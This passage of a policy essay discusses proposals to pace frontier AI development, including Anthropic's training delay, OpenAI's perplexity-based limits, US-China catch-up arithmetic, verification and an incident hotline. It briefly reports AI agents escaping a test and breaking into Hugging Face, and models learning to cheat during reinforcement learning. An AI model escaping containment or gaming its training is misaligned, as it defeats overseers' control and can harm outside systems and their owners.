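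Critics of the Trump administration share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down.

Compliance costs are one way that rules can favour large companies. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.5% of a company's revenue if it brings in $10 billion, but half if it brings in $100 million. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to pay these costs as soon as it became a serious rival.

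A limit on how fast models improve can also affect competition differently from a limit on how capable they become. If every developer may improve its models by at most ten points a year on some index, a company that is 15 points behind will stay 15 points behind. If nobody may go above a fixed level, the leader has to wait there while the others catch up. The fixed limit therefore helps competition more, at least among companies below it, but it also holds the leader back more, so a leader that mainly wanted to protect its position would prefer the limit on speed.

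Amodei's wish to limit the rate of progress fits that description, but he also worries that AI will improve faster than researchers can make it safe, and a limit would address that directly. Since motives can't settle whether the proposal is good, it is more useful to check whether a pact leaves prices and customers alone, lets newcomers join on the same terms, and has an end date and a supervisor outside the industry.

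### What the companies did in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside companies. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei repeats that he does not want to stop AI development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

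He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Because Anthropic acted alone, the delay avoids the antitrust problem, but its rivals remain free to continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If a new model made that research twice as fast, the company would lose the equivalent of seven days' work at the new pace.

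The six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous AI very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay, so its researchers keep making discoveries they can use in January. Other developers don't have to wait, and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

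The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them well, for example to improve security, which makes a model harder to steal however soon rivals build a similar one. But as the estimate illustrates, delaying one company is not the same as delaying the whole field.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's delay, the plan depends on an agreement among competitors, so the law on joint restraints is again an obstacle.

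OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here *N* is the number of words in a test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a minimum score that no model could go below unless it had extra safeguards.

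Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. A developer could make its model's predictions less confident, so that the right word gets a probability of 25% instead of 50%. The perplexity would double and the model would look weaker, but it could still write the same text by choosing the word it ranks highest.

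Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Models have learned to cheat during this kind of training, so a badly chosen limit could encourage the behaviour that worried Amodei.

### How much time could the United States buy?

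Suppose the United States slowed its developers down and China did not. Let *L* be the American lead in months and *f* the speed of American progress as a fraction of its earlier speed. If Chinese progress continued at the old American speed, China would draw level after

L / (1 − f) months

If the United States has a six-month lead and China advances at the speed American developers kept before slowing down, China would catch up in 24 months if American developers slowed to three quarters of that speed, and in 12 months if they slowed to half. In both cases, a given capability would arrive at most six months later than it otherwise would, because China would reach it by then. The United States can't delay the frontier by more than its lead without letting China go ahead, however it spreads out the slowdown.

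The best measurements put that lead at roughly four to eight months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from and copy. Tighter export controls could slow them further. But a delay of a year or more would most likely need China's agreement. If both countries developed AI at three quarters of their former speed for four years, they would delay the frontier by a year without changing the lead.

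*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but questions how much depends on a small lead in models. Bauschard argues that Amodei doesn't adequately support his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, since factories, energy, engineers and alliances also determine a country's power. If Bauschard is right, the United States could give up more of its lead for the sake of safety than the government assumes.

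### What an agreement with China would need

The two governments would first have to choose what to limit. Computing power is easier to measure than ability because it depends on chips and large data centres. But Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed more than computing to recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became four times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could stay within a fixed computing limit and build a model that would originally have required 16 times that limit. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would also restrict harmless uses.

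A limit on dangerous abilities would serve the purpose more directly, but a developer can hide what its model can do or keep the model private, so inspectors would have to see more than finished products. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes are also meant to examine how companies train their models, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. China would be unlikely to let an American organisation inspect its companies this way, and the United States would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. Inspectors who see enough to verify a limit may also see the research methods that give a company its lead. Using inspectors from neutral countries might reduce that problem, but both governments would have to trust them with very valuable secrets.

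A lead gives the United States some protection if China cheats. Suppose both countries stop at their present levels, but a Chinese developer secretly continues at its normal speed. The United States stays ahead if

d + r < L

where *d* is the number of months it takes to discover the cheating and *r* is the number it takes to restart American development. With a six-month lead, three months to detect a violation and one to restart leave the United States two months ahead. If detection takes six months, it falls a month behind. Better verification can therefore make up for a smaller lead.

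China has no lead to protect it if the other side cheats on an agreement to slow down, and secret American progress would put it further behind. It would therefore need stronger assurance of compliance than the United States would, even though most of the American debate is about Chinese cheating.

The countries would also disagree about the type of limit. Limiting both countries to the same rate of progress would preserve the American lead, which Chinese leaders have little reason to accept. A fixed limit on how capable models can be would let Chinese developers catch up, which would suit China better but remove the American margin for error. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls, so under his proposal China would have to accept both a limit on its models and a continued shortage of chips. Looser controls are one of the main things the United States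 could offer in return, but they would shrink the lead that makes an agreement less risky for the United States.

Good inspections could be enough to keep an agreement going if the two governments are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need penalties.

### Talks between governments

Official talks have so far dealt with accidents rather than with slowing AI development. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xi said AI must develop under human control. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

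A hotline can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick and believable explanation could stop them from retaliating. But a hotline doesn't require anyone to test more or train less, and neither country can use it to check the other's models. It may help a later agreement mainly by getting officials used to sharing information about failures.

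Trump and Xi planned to meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States. Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

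Disclosure and independent checks would help with verification, and both countries might find them easier to accept than a limit on their models. But the G20 cannot enforce what its members sign, and a text that suits all of them may be too vague to check. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.
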